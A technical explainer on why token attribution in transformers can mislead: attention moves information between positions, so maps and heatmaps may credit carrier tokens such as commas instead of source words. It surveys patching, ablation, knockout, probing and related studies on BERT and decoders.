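# When information moves between token positions in transformers and misleads attribution

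## How transformers move information between positions, and what attribution assumes

Token-level attribution scores how much each piece of a neural network's input contributed to its output. Developers use it to debug failures and look for bias, for example by finding which words lowered a model's rating of a job application. Most of the networks they study this way are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks or, in images, small patches) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token's position. Information moves between these vectors at every layer, so halfway through the network, the vector at a comma may hold the sentiment of the whole clause before it. Scoring that vector and displaying the result over the comma would wrongly attribute to the comma information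 that came from the clause.

### Positions, hidden states and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. A token's place in the sequence is its position, and the vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and its position. From the first layer onward, it can also depend on other tokens.

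Each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which transforms every position separately, and attention, which passes information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that attention is the only part that does this. So any information at one position that came from a word at another must have travelled through attention.

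To update a position, the model multiplies its hidden state by a learned matrix to get a query. Two further matrices turn the hidden state at every readable position into a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The results are the attention weights. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

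$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division offsets the large dot products that long vectors can produce, which would otherwise push the softmax to an extreme where training signals nearly vanish. The attention map is the table of weights, with one row per reading position and one column per position read. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and map. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

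The attention formula multiplies weights by values, which the model computes from hidden states. After the first layer, the formula no longer uses the tokens themselves. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) also stress that where a head reads is separable from what it copies. If a head puts a large weight on a position whose value vector is tiny, it moves almost nothing from that position.

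The model adds the output of each part to what was already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell}=x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. The literature calls this running sum the residual stream. Information written into it stays until some later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues believe that parts of the vector often serve tokens other than the one at that position.

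In an encoder, every position can attend to every other. In a decoder, the type used in most text generators, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those scores into weights of zero. Information in a decoder therefore moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model can't combine information from a whole phrase until the phrase's last token, and it may well do so at the next token instead.

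### Source and carrier

"Which token mattered?" can refer to the source, which is the input token that would change the output if replaced, or to the carrier, which is the position whose hidden state held the information on its way to the output. The source and carrier would be at the same position if information never moved between positions, and much attribution work proceeds as if they were.

Reading attention maps is the approach most affected by the difference between a word and the hidden state at its position. The analyst takes the row for the position where the model produces its answer and treats each weight as the importance of the word in that column. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how transformers and the encoder model BERT set off a wave of attention visualisation, and then a dispute over whether attention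 explains a model at all. The objection relevant here is that the columns stand for words only in layer 1. From layer 2 on they stand for hidden states, and *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), a study of syntax in encoder attention, warned that a head reading a word's position is usually reading a mixture of several words.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how well attention weights track the importance of input words. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, blanked out the input words one at a time, and compared each word's effect on the prediction with the attention it received from the position that feeds the classifier. The rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, 0.10 in layer 2, slightly below zero in layers 3 and 4, and only 0.29 in layer 6. The correlation varied widely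 across sentences (about ±0.5 in the middle layers), so for some sentences attention matched word importance even in the deeper layers.

A stranger failure can occur even in the first layer. *InversionView* (2024) is a method that generates other inputs that produce nearly the same internal vector. Whatever those inputs share must be what the vector encodes. On arithmetic problems, the method found a head that attended almost entirely to one digit, yet whose output also carried information about another. The head would have distributed its attention differently if that other digit had fallen in a different range, so the low weight on the digit still conveyed information about its value.

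Raw attention does better in practice than this suggests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens, which should destroy the right answer, and then zeroing all the other tokens instead, which should preserve it. On reading comprehension, averaged attention got a combined score of 72. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input, scored 62, plain gradients −3 and a random ranking 2. Attention probably does well here because the model copies the answer from a passage in the prompt, and much of the copied information is still at the answer's own position. On film reviews, where the evidence is more spread out, averaged attention scored only 12, though the best method scored just 30.

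Gradient and replacement methods start from the input. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, $f_w(x)$ is the model's score for output word $w$ given the embeddings $x$. The simplest gradient method takes the length of $\nabla_{x_i} f_w(x)$, meaning how steeply the score responds to small changes in the embedding of token $i$. A replacement method removes or swaps the token and records how far the score falls. Both act before layer 1, where a position still holds only its own token, and any detour through a comma happens inside $f$. They look for sources and don't need to know the carriers. (Taking the gradient at a middle layer forfeits this protection, because the thing scored is then a hidden state.)

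Gradient and replacement methods have their own faults. When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position, its softmax is saturated and the gradient through it almost vanishes. Elhage and colleagues note that this can hide a token that was crucial in determining where the head attended. Replacing tokens can produce unnatural text on which the model behaves oddly. Removing a carrier token, such as a comma, may also destroy the place where information from other tokens would have gathered, so the comma still gets some credit.

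The remaining approach reads hidden states position by position. The analyst takes a middle or late layer, scores each state with a classifier or measures it along a direction associated with, say, positive sentiment, and colours the text accordingly. As with an attention map, each number describes a hidden state but is labelled with a token. This labelling has some basis, since *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that a token's identity often remains recoverable at its own position even when other tokens have contributed more to the state there. But recovering a token's identity doesn't show that the state contains only information about that token.

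### A worked example

Take a decoder with two layers and one head per layer, running on three tokens: "loves", a comma and "feels". Leave out the feed-forward parts and the running state that each layer adds to. In layer 1 the comma reads "loves" with weight 0.9 and itself with 0.1, while the other two positions read only themselves. In layer 2 "feels", where the model must predict the next word, reads the comma at 0.8, "loves" at 0.1 and itself at 0.1. With rows and columns in the order of the text, the layer-1 map and the row for "feels" in layer 2 are

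$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&0.1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2[\text{feels}]=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Somebody who looks at the last map sees the comma at 0.8 and "loves" at 0.1, and concludes that the model went by punctuation. But nine tenths of what "feels" got from the comma had come from "loves". Multiplying the row by the layer-1 map gives the shares of the original tokens:

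- "loves": 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82
- the comma: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- "feels": 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

Elhage and colleagues derive the same product for real attention heads. When one head copies what an earlier head wrote, the pair behaves like a single head whose map is $A_2A_1$. Attention rollout carries this multiplication through all layers and allows for the running state, which lets each position keep its own content and would shift some of the credit back towards that position's own token.

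Both readings of the example are correct, since the comma is the main carrier of the information and "loves" is its main source. The comma is a realistic choice because sentiment information does collect at commas in language models.

### Testing where the information is

Attention weights alone can't show which states a model relies on, so researchers change the states and measure how the output changes. In the example, suppose "loves" starts with one unit of positive sentiment, "hates" in its place starts with one unit of negative sentiment, and the comma and "feels" start with none. The model chooses between "happy" and "sad" using logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. The logit for "happy" minus the logit for "sad" equals the sentiment that has reached the last position. This logit difference is +0.82 with "loves" and −0.82 with "hates", assuming the attention weights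 are the same for both words, though in a real model they would be only roughly the same.

| Intervention | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| "loves" text, untouched | +0.82 |
| "hates" text, untouched | −0.82 |
| "hates" text, comma's state after layer 1 taken from the "loves" run | +0.62 |
| "hates" text, first word's state after layer 1 taken from the "loves" run | −0.62 |
| "loves" text, comma's state after layer 1 set to zero | +0.10 |
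| "loves" text, comma blocked from reading "loves" in layer 1 | +0.10 |
| "loves" text, "feels" blocked from reading the comma in layer 2 | +0.50 |
| "loves" text, "feels" blocked from reading "loves" in layer 2 | +0.80 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures. Each part of the network adds to the logits, so the logit difference shows contributions at their actual size, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Anything that favours both answers equally also cancels out. However, damage can look like repair. Wiping every state in the "hates" run would move the difference from −0.82 to zero, halfway to the "loves" result, without supplying any positive sentiment.

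**Activation patching** copies a hidden state from one run into another. The experimenter runs the model on the "loves" text and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the "hates" text and replaces one state with its saved counterpart. After layer 1, patching the comma closes 88% of the gap between the two unpatched runs, and patching the first word closes 12%. Before layer 1, patching the comma has no effect because its embedding is the same in both texts, while patching the first word closes the whole gap. In a patching experiment, moved information appears as a shift like this from one position to another between one layer and the next.

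Patching can only reveal what differs between the two texts, so comparing "loves" with "hates" will not find the components that decide an adjective should come next. Copying a state from the intact text into the altered one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests agree in the example, but Heimersheim and Nanda show why they need not. If the model stored the sentiment at both a comma and a full stop, and either copy were enough, corrupting one would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss both. If the model needed both copies, restoring only one would change nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping in another word rather than adding random noise to the embeddings, because the model then still runs on the kind of input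 it was trained on.

**Ablation** removes a state without replacing it with a specific alternative. In the example, setting the comma's state to zero reduces the difference from 0.82 to 0.10. A state of zeros may never occur in a real model, so many researchers substitute an average over many texts, but the result then depends on the texts. If three quarters of them were positive, the average comma would carry positive sentiment, and the difference would fall only to 0.46. Ablating a whole state also removes everything else it held, which is a reason to remove only one direction, such as the one for sentiment, when that direction is known. Because models sometimes compensate for ablation, a small effect is weak evidence that a component was idle. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and cite a measurement in which the backup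 heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Geva and colleagues introduced **attention knockout**, which cuts the connection between two positions without editing the states. The experimenter sets the score for that pair to minus infinity in every head, usually over a window of neighbouring layers, since otherwise the position could read the same information a layer earlier or later. Geva and colleagues present it as a test of where information travels, whereas patching finds where it is located. In the example, blocking attention from "feels" to "loves" lowers the difference only from 0.82 to 0.80, although "loves" is the source. The route shows up only when the comma is blocked from attending to "loves" in layer 1. Blocking attention from "feels" to the comma lowers the difference to 0.50, a smaller drop than one might expect from a connection with weight 0.8. The softmax redistributes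 the freed weight to the remaining positions, so "feels" now attends directly to "loves" with weight 0.5. Because a knockout measures what the model does without a connection, it can understate what the connection contributed.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. Trained on the comma's states after layer 1, it would tell "loves" texts from "hates" texts every time, while before layer 1 it would do no better than chance. This is useful evidence that the information has reached the comma, but it doesn't show how much the output depends on it. A probe on the first word after layer 1 would be just as accurate, though that state accounts for only 12% of the difference in output, and both probes would stay perfect even if layer 2 stopped reading the comma. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, high accuracy shows that the states correlate with the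 property, but not whether the model uses it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a further concern that a complex probe may infer something the network never uses in its computation. Researchers partly control for this by checking how well the same probe learns randomised labels.

These tools can disagree similarly in a real network. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applied all of them to Laya, a 28-layer encoder that picks among answer options. Each option has a short name and a description, and the model reads the option's score at a marker token placed in front of it. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version followed the name in 67% of 320 test items. Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut that to 16%, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers from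 reading the question, the other options or the text had no effect, so it is hard to argue that any knockout would have produced the drop. The patching results were consistent with this. Marker states from the unaltered run undid the effect of the swap from layer 16 on, while states from the description, question or text restored nothing.

Probes could decode the name from the marker's state at layer 0, long before the layers where blocking the name made a difference. Averaged over heads, the attention weight on the name rose and fell across layers roughly in step with the knockout effects (rank correlation 0.73), but across individual heads the correlation was 0.01. Ablating any single head changed the result by at most 9 points, which suggests that a search for one responsible head would have failed anyway. The experiments used synthetic data and a single architecture, so the layer numbers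 are unlikely to carry over to other models. Khan and colleagues had also written down predictions before running the experiments, including that the name would be read in the first third of the network. Of the twelve predictions they could score, nine were wrong.

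## BERT: how much of a word remains at its own position

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured how much of a word stays at its own position in BERT-Base, a 12-layer encoder that Google released in 2018. They used 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases, 21,723 tokens in all. By one measure, a word typically supplies about a tenth of the final hidden state at its own position, yet by another, the word can still be identified from that state 93% of the time. BERT is small and old by current standards, and these numbers may not hold for recent models.

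### How much of the state comes from the word

The first measure, Hidden Token Attribution, is a gradient method applied inside the network. It measures how steeply a single hidden state, and not the model's answer, responds to each embedding. With $x_i^0$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $x_j^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, the contribution of token $i$ to that state is

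$$c_{i,j}^{\ell}=\frac{\left\lVert \partial x_j^{\ell}/\partial x_i^{0}\right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial x_j^{\ell}/\partial x_k^{0}\right\rVert}$$

The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a table of numbers, and the double bars reduce that table to a single number measuring its size. Dividing by the sum over all tokens $k$ makes the contributions to each state add up to one. The relevant value is $c_{j,j}^{\ell}$, a word's contribution to the state at its own position.

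The median contribution of a word to the state at its own position fell to 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. These shares are still well above an equal split, which would give each token about 2%, since the texts averaged about 53 tokens. Through layer 3, a word was always the largest single contributor to its own state. Some other token contributed more at 18% of positions by layer 6, and at 30% in the last two layers. Labeling a last-layer state with the word at its position therefore names the largest contributor 70% of the time, but it leaves out the other tokens, which typically contribute nearly 90% of the state.

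Most of the information from other tokens came from close by. The nearest neighbours contributed the most in every layer, and the share from distant tokens grew only in the later layers. Attention can reach any position as easily as any other, so BERT must have learned this preference from text. A wrong label will therefore often be off by only a word or two. The [CLS] token, which BERT's designers put at the start of every input for judgements about the whole text, was an exception.

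### Recovering the word anyway

For the second measurement, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the embedding at a position from the hidden state at that position. They then found the token in the same text whose embedding was closest in angle to the map's output. On texts outside the training set, this token was the correct one for 93% of last-layer states.

Without the map, picking the embedding nearest to the hidden state worked up to about layer 4 and then got steadily worse. A map trained on layer 1 fell below 70% on layers 11 and 12, while one trained on layer 12 did better on most earlier layers than on layer 12 itself. So the way the state encodes the word changes with depth, but the features the layer-12 map relies on are present from early on.

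The test was easier than it may sound, because the map only had to pick the right token from the 26 to 92 in the same text, not from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. BERT's embeddings also include a vector for the token's place in the sequence, so a map that recovered only the place could have found the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the 93% came from position.

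Even so, at least 23% of last-layer states must have been influenced more by another token than by their own and still identified their own. Another token contributed more at 30% of positions, and the map failed at only 7%.

This is possible because identifying a word requires little information. Picking one token out of 60 takes about six bits, and a BERT state has 768 numbers. If a state held its own word along one direction and context along nine others, all at equal strength, the word would make up only a tenth of the state, but a linear map that used only the first direction would recover it every time. As with any probe, this success wouldn't show that later layers use that direction more than the other nine.

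Decoders offer an extreme case. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same state at the last token. The proof uses the fact that a standard decoder is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of its parameters. For any two prompts, the distance between their last states is therefore either zero for every setting of the parameters or zero only on a set with no volume. The first is impossible because some setting always separates the two prompts. Random initialisation then has probability zero of landing on the zero-volume set, and gradient descent can't move the model onto it in any finite number of steps. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models.

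The last state therefore identifies its own token and every earlier one. Being able to recover a word from a state is not enough to make the state "about" that word, because the last state would then be about the whole prompt. For attribution, it matters how easily a later layer can read the word from the state, and whether it does.

The gradient share also has limits. It measures the response to tiny changes in an embedding, which can be small even when replacing the word would have a large effect. It counts all directions of the state equally, including any that later layers don't use. It also ignores the embedding's length. Suppose a state equals $x_a+3x_b$, where $x_a$ has length 1 and $x_b$ has length 0.1. Word $a$ has a gradient share of 25%, but its share is 77% if we compare the lengths of the two words' contributions, 1 and 0.3. Both figures correctly describe the same sum, so the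 10.7% is good evidence of heavy mixing but poor evidence of an exact proportion.

### Attention weights that change nothing

*On Identifiability in Transformers* also contains a proof that, in a long enough text, a head's attention weights are not the only ones that could have produced its output.

For one reading position, the head's output is $aT$. Here $a$ is the row of $n$ attention weights, and each row of the matrix $T$ is the vector that the head would copy from one position at full weight. The head computes $T=XW_VW_O$ from the hidden states $X$. The matrix $W_V$ first shrinks each state to the head dimension $d_v$, which is 64 in BERT-Base, and $W_O$ expands the result again. However long the text, the rows of $T$ therefore span at most 64 dimensions. If $n$ is larger than that, some combination of the rows must cancel out, meaning that there is a non-zero $u$ with $uT=0$. Adding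 it to the weights changes nothing:

$$(a+u)T=aT$$

Attention weights must also be positive and sum to one. To keep the sum at one, the entries of $u$ must add up to zero, which adds one more linear equation. The solutions then form a space of at least $n-d_v-1$ dimensions, so BERT-Base has nonzero solutions whenever the text is longer than 65 tokens. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so every weight in $a$ is positive and stays positive if $u$ is small enough. Any smaller multiple of $u$ also works, so infinitely many valid attention maps give exactly the same output.

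Even a head with dimension 1 and three positions can produce the same output from different attention weights. If the values at the three positions are 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. An analyst would call the middle token dominant in the first case and minor in the second.

The result is narrower than it may sound. The model computes one definite set of weights from its queries and keys, and the alternatives are weights that it didn't use. But the proof does show that part of a weight pattern can have no effect on anything downstream. Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as what remains after removing that part:

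$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{null}(T)}\,A$$

where $\mathrm{null}(T)$ is the set of all $u$ with $uT=0$. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to roughly (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which again gives 2. These numbers no longer sum to one, and in other cases some can be negative, so they are not shares. They are the smallest weights that produce the same output, and that choice favours positions with large values. The third token now ranks above the first, although neither original map put it there.

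Effective attention has so far been used mainly to study BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each sentence or passage in the input and is an early example of an attention sink. Earlier work found that separators attract a lot of attention in the middle layers and suggested, based on gradients, that attending to them does nothing. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, the separator peak was absent from effective attention. A sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 also disappeared, though full stops and commas still tended to get more effective attention than the separator or the start token.

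This supports the idea that the peak is irrelevant, but effective and raw attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens. A separator that contributes nothing in a long text would therefore keep its full peak in a short one.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The proof appeared during the dispute over attention as explanation, which Jain and Wallace had opened in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. As Brunner and colleagues summarise it, Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed only weakly to moderately with gradient scores, and that they could construct different weights that left the model's decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith zeroed attention weights in order of size and in order of gradient score, and the model's classification changed sooner under the gradient order. If the weights were the best guide to importance, removing the largest first should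 have changed it soonest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that alternative weights are easy to find, but showed that they did worse on a simple diagnostic task, which suggests that the learned weights contained something useful.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. The alternative weights are a serious problem if it does, but not if an explanation only has to describe accurately what the model did on this input, because the model never used those weights. Serrano and Smith's result counts against attention on either view, because it concerns the actual weights. Most of this evidence came from recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, an older design. In transformers, each layer mixes the states again, which is a further problem that neither side's experiments addressed.

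One proposed repair keeps the attention map but takes account of what the head copies. Kobayashi and colleagues suggested it in 2020, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, restate it. In place of the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ with which position $i$ reads position $j$, the analyst uses the length of the vector that the head adds:

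$$\left\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\,x_jW_VW_O\right\rVert$$

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector gives a score of 0.08 for a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1, and 0.2 for a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1, so the smaller weight gets the higher score. This would discount a separator with a tiny value vector in a text of any length.

Kobayashi and colleagues later extended their analysis to the feed-forward networks. Each network receives a state that already mixes information from different positions, and it can strengthen some contributions and weaken others. They ranked the contributions before and after this step on 992 Wikipedia excerpts and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. The change averaged 0.21 across the layers of BERT-Base and 0.15 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI decoder. The networks tended to strengthen links within compound expressions,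 such as the one between "soap" and "opera". The addition and normalisation steps around the networks partly undid the effect.

Weighting by length corrects the numbers in an attention map, but after layer 1 the columns still represent hidden states, not words. To trace these states back to input tokens, an analyst would have to chain the corrected maps across layers, as attention rollout does with raw weights.

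An accurate description of one layer may reveal little about how a model solves its task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using strings of balanced brackets, known as Dyck languages. The textbook method for processing these strings is to keep a stack of unclosed brackets and match each closing bracket to the most recent one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that focused on the last unclosed bracket and so seemed to act as a stack.

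Wen and colleagues proved, for a simplified two-layer transformer, that good predictions require only that the two brackets of a matched pair cancel in their effect on later predictions. Inserting "()" into a string never changes which closing bracket may come next, so if each inserted pair had a leftover effect, enough pairs would outweigh the rest of the string. For example, suppose a head attends equally to all three brackets in "{()". If "(" and ")" contribute opposite vectors, only the contribution of "{" is left, and the model can predict that the next closing bracket must be "}" even though the head's attention map is flat.

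Accordingly, trained models with at least 97% accuracy typically didn't show the stack-like pattern, so the earlier finding was more the exception than the rule. Wen and colleagues argue that the reverse inference, from a readable pattern to the model's method, is also unsafe, though their main proofs and experiments concern the first direction. They also say that their results don't contradict work that traces a whole circuit through a particular model, since they object to inspecting one component alone.

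### How long a decoder keeps its own token

BERT is trained to predict hidden words at their own positions, which favors keeping information about each word in place. A decoder is trained to predict the next token, so a state that starts out representing "musical" may have to end up predicting "chord".

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) describe each decoder state as both predicting the next token and storing information for later positions. Training adjusts the computation at a position using the error of its own prediction and the errors of all later ones. To test whether the two functions conflict, they added an extra slot after every token to make the prediction, which left the token's own slot free for storage. This lowered the loss at all five sizes they trained, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and also beat a control that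 had the same extra computation but still used one slot for both functions. The main comparisons used a single training run per model, though a three-run check at one size agreed. Storage and prediction seem to compete for the same state, at least in ordinary decoders of this size.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked for the depth at which a position's state switches from representing its own token to predicting the next one. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle-layer state as if it were the final one and lists the resulting tokens. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia sequences through Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer decoder, and counted how often the top five tokens included the position's own token and how often they included the next one. Early states decoded to their own token and late states to the next, while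 many in between decoded to nothing sensible. The switch came around layer 17, about two thirds of the way through. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar switch at other depths.

Individual tokens varied a good deal. In a passage containing "musical chord into the", the state at "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20. The state at "chord" no longer decoded to its own word by layer 11, and at layer 18 it decoded to "into", the correct next word.

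Other logit lens studies put the change earlier. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 forms the correct next token roughly in its middle layers, and *LLM-Microscope* (2025) says that models quickly turn inputs into predictions and then refine those predictions. The layer-by-layer count is better evidence for recent decoders, because GPT-2 is a much older model and the statement in *LLM-Microscope* is a general description of what the lens shows.

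All of these results share a weakness, because a state can stop decoding to its own token and still contain it in a direction that the output step ignores. Probes can pick up such directions. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on 25 models to identify a word's lexeme, or base form ("walk" for "walked"). The table gives the probes' accuracy on English text at three depths.

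| Model | Type | Start | Halfway | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | encoder | 85.8% | 66.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | decoder | 84.0% | 67.1% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | decoder | 94.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | decoder | 86.4% | 79.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | decoder | 91.6% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | decoder | 98.0% | 86.5% | 77.2% |

The larger decoders kept more of the word than BERT did, although they didn't need to output it. In Gemma, the probe's accuracy was still 73% at the last layer, long after the logit lens had switched to the next token. Model size may explain part of the gap, since a wider state gives a linear probe more dimensions to use. BERT's 51% is compatible with the earlier 93%, because the probe had to identify the word among all the lexemes in its training data, while the candidates in the earlier test were only the tokens of one text.

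When Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label, the probes learned these labels almost as well as the real ones, with about 63% accuracy at Llama's last layer. They conclude that the probes mostly picked up surface regularities and not lexical structure. This matters less for how much of a word remains at its own position, because a probe can learn an arbitrary label for "walked" only if the word can be identified from the states.

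They also probed the output of the attention heads separately. In the middle layers, this recovered the lexeme only 20–40% of the time, compared with 60–90% for the full state. Information about the word seems to remain mainly in the running sum that each layer adds to, while attention brings in information from other positions.

Some of the information a position picks up from other tokens is the identity of the previous token. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, probed a small 12-layer decoder for the previous token at each position. The probe's loss was 2.16 at layer 10 and rose to 3.98 by layer 12, compared with 5.24 for guessing from the current token alone. The previous token was therefore decodable for most of the network but became much harder to decode in the last two layers.

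The model also used this record. When Kim disabled the three heads that attended most strongly to the previous token, the loss on words that completed a pair seen earlier in the text rose by 0.30. Disabling control heads raised it by 0.02. When a later position in such a model attends to "chord", the useful information at "chord" may be that the previous word was "musical".

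## Sentiment collected at commas and full stops

A comma has almost no meaning of its own, so if editing the hidden state at a comma changes a language model's assessment of a film, the relevant information must have come from other words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran such experiments on two families of decoders, GPT-2 and Pythia. They found that the models collect part of a text's sentiment at commas, full stops and certain nouns, and that later positions read it from there. They named this the summarization motif, which is unrelated to asking a model to write a summary.

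The paper's best evidence comes from Pythia-2.8b, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters. Editing the model's activations at two commas in a short story changed its output about as much as editing them at the phrases before the commas. Later work found something similar at full stops in other small models, but not in all of them.

### A direction for sentiment

To see where sentiment goes, Tigges and colleagues first needed to measure it in a single hidden state. They generated short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the states at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods takes the average state for positive adjectives and subtracts the average state for negative ones. The difference is itself a vector, and its direction serves as a scale. If $d$ is the vector of length one in this direction, the sentiment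 score of a hidden state $x$ is the dot product

$$s=x\cdot d$$

Higher scores mean more positive sentiment. An experimenter can also use $d$ to edit the sentiment in a state and leave the rest alone. Subtracting $(x\cdot d)\,d$ removes it. Adding back the score of a state $x'$ from a run on another text replaces it:

$$x-(x\cdot d)\,d+(x'\cdot d)\,d$$

For example, if the state is (3, 2) and the sentiment direction is the first axis, removing the sentiment component gives (0, 2), and replacing it with a score of −3 gives (−3, 2).

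The other four methods cluster the states into two groups, train a linear classifier on them, find the direction in which they vary most, or use gradient descent to find the direction whose replacement changes the model's answer most. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions were similar. The cosine between any two of them was between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction), while their cosine with a random direction was always below 0.03.

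The methods differed more in how well they controlled the output. In Pythia-1.4b, replacing the score along the gradient-descent direction reversed the model's prediction on every toy review and on 53.5% of real review phrases. The other four directions reversed 73% to 86% of the toy predictions but only 12% to 17% of the real ones, and a random direction reversed almost none. Only the gradient-descent direction was trained directly to change the model's answer, so some of its advantage may come from pushing the model into unnatural states. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk. But the direction was trained only on toy reviews, so its success on real ones is reassuring.

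Even at an emotional word, the score soon depends on other words. On "You never fail. Don't doubt it", GPT-2 Small's state at "doubt" was negative after layer 1 and positive by layer 10. Across 27 such negations, between 78% and 100% of the scores changed sign, depending on the method. A heatmap of layer 10 would therefore mark "doubt" as positive, which is right for the phrase, even though much of that score comes from "Don't".

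### From the adjective to the word "movie"

The full template for the toy reviews ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model must predict the next word. The second "movie" comes after both the adjective and the verb, so attention can carry information from both to it. Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuit, the set of components that produces GPT-2 Small's answer. They used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another.

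The circuit has nine attention heads. At the second "movie", two heads in layer 7 attend mainly to the adjective and the verb and write the sentiment of those words into the state there. At the last position, a head in layer 8 reads mainly from "movie". A head in layer 9 reads from "movie", the adjective and the verb, while two heads in layer 10 read mostly from the adjective and the verb. The other three heads do similar jobs with smaller effects.

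In this model, most of the sentiment reached the last position directly from the adjective and the verb, but a small part went through "movie". Patching what the two layer-7 heads at "movie" pass to later components shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The same heads had no such effect at other positions, which is good evidence that the model uses "movie" specifically.

An attention map averaged over the circuit would therefore mostly highlight the right words. A map of the layer-8 head alone would highlight "movie". A heatmap of the layer-8 hidden states would probably show "movie" as positive in a glowing review and negative in a harsh one, and a user who saw only glowing reviews might conclude that the model treats "movie" as praise.

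### Who loves parties and who hates them

The detour is much larger in a task that requires tracking two people separately. Each story introduces two characters with opposite tastes. For example, "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible" is followed by a sentence saying that Mary loves parties and joins them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The logit difference is measured between "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do the task.

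Here the sentiment passed through two sets of intermediate positions. At the second "John" and at "feels", a group of heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words of the phrase. At "very", later heads attended mainly to the second "John" and to "feels". The pattern also held when Tigges and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, so the heads were not just placing large weights on a comma with nothing to copy.

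An attention map for "very" would highlight "John" and "feels", neither of which shows whether John likes parties. A map for "feels" would highlight a comma. An analyst would have to go back a third step, to the map for the comma, to find "hates".

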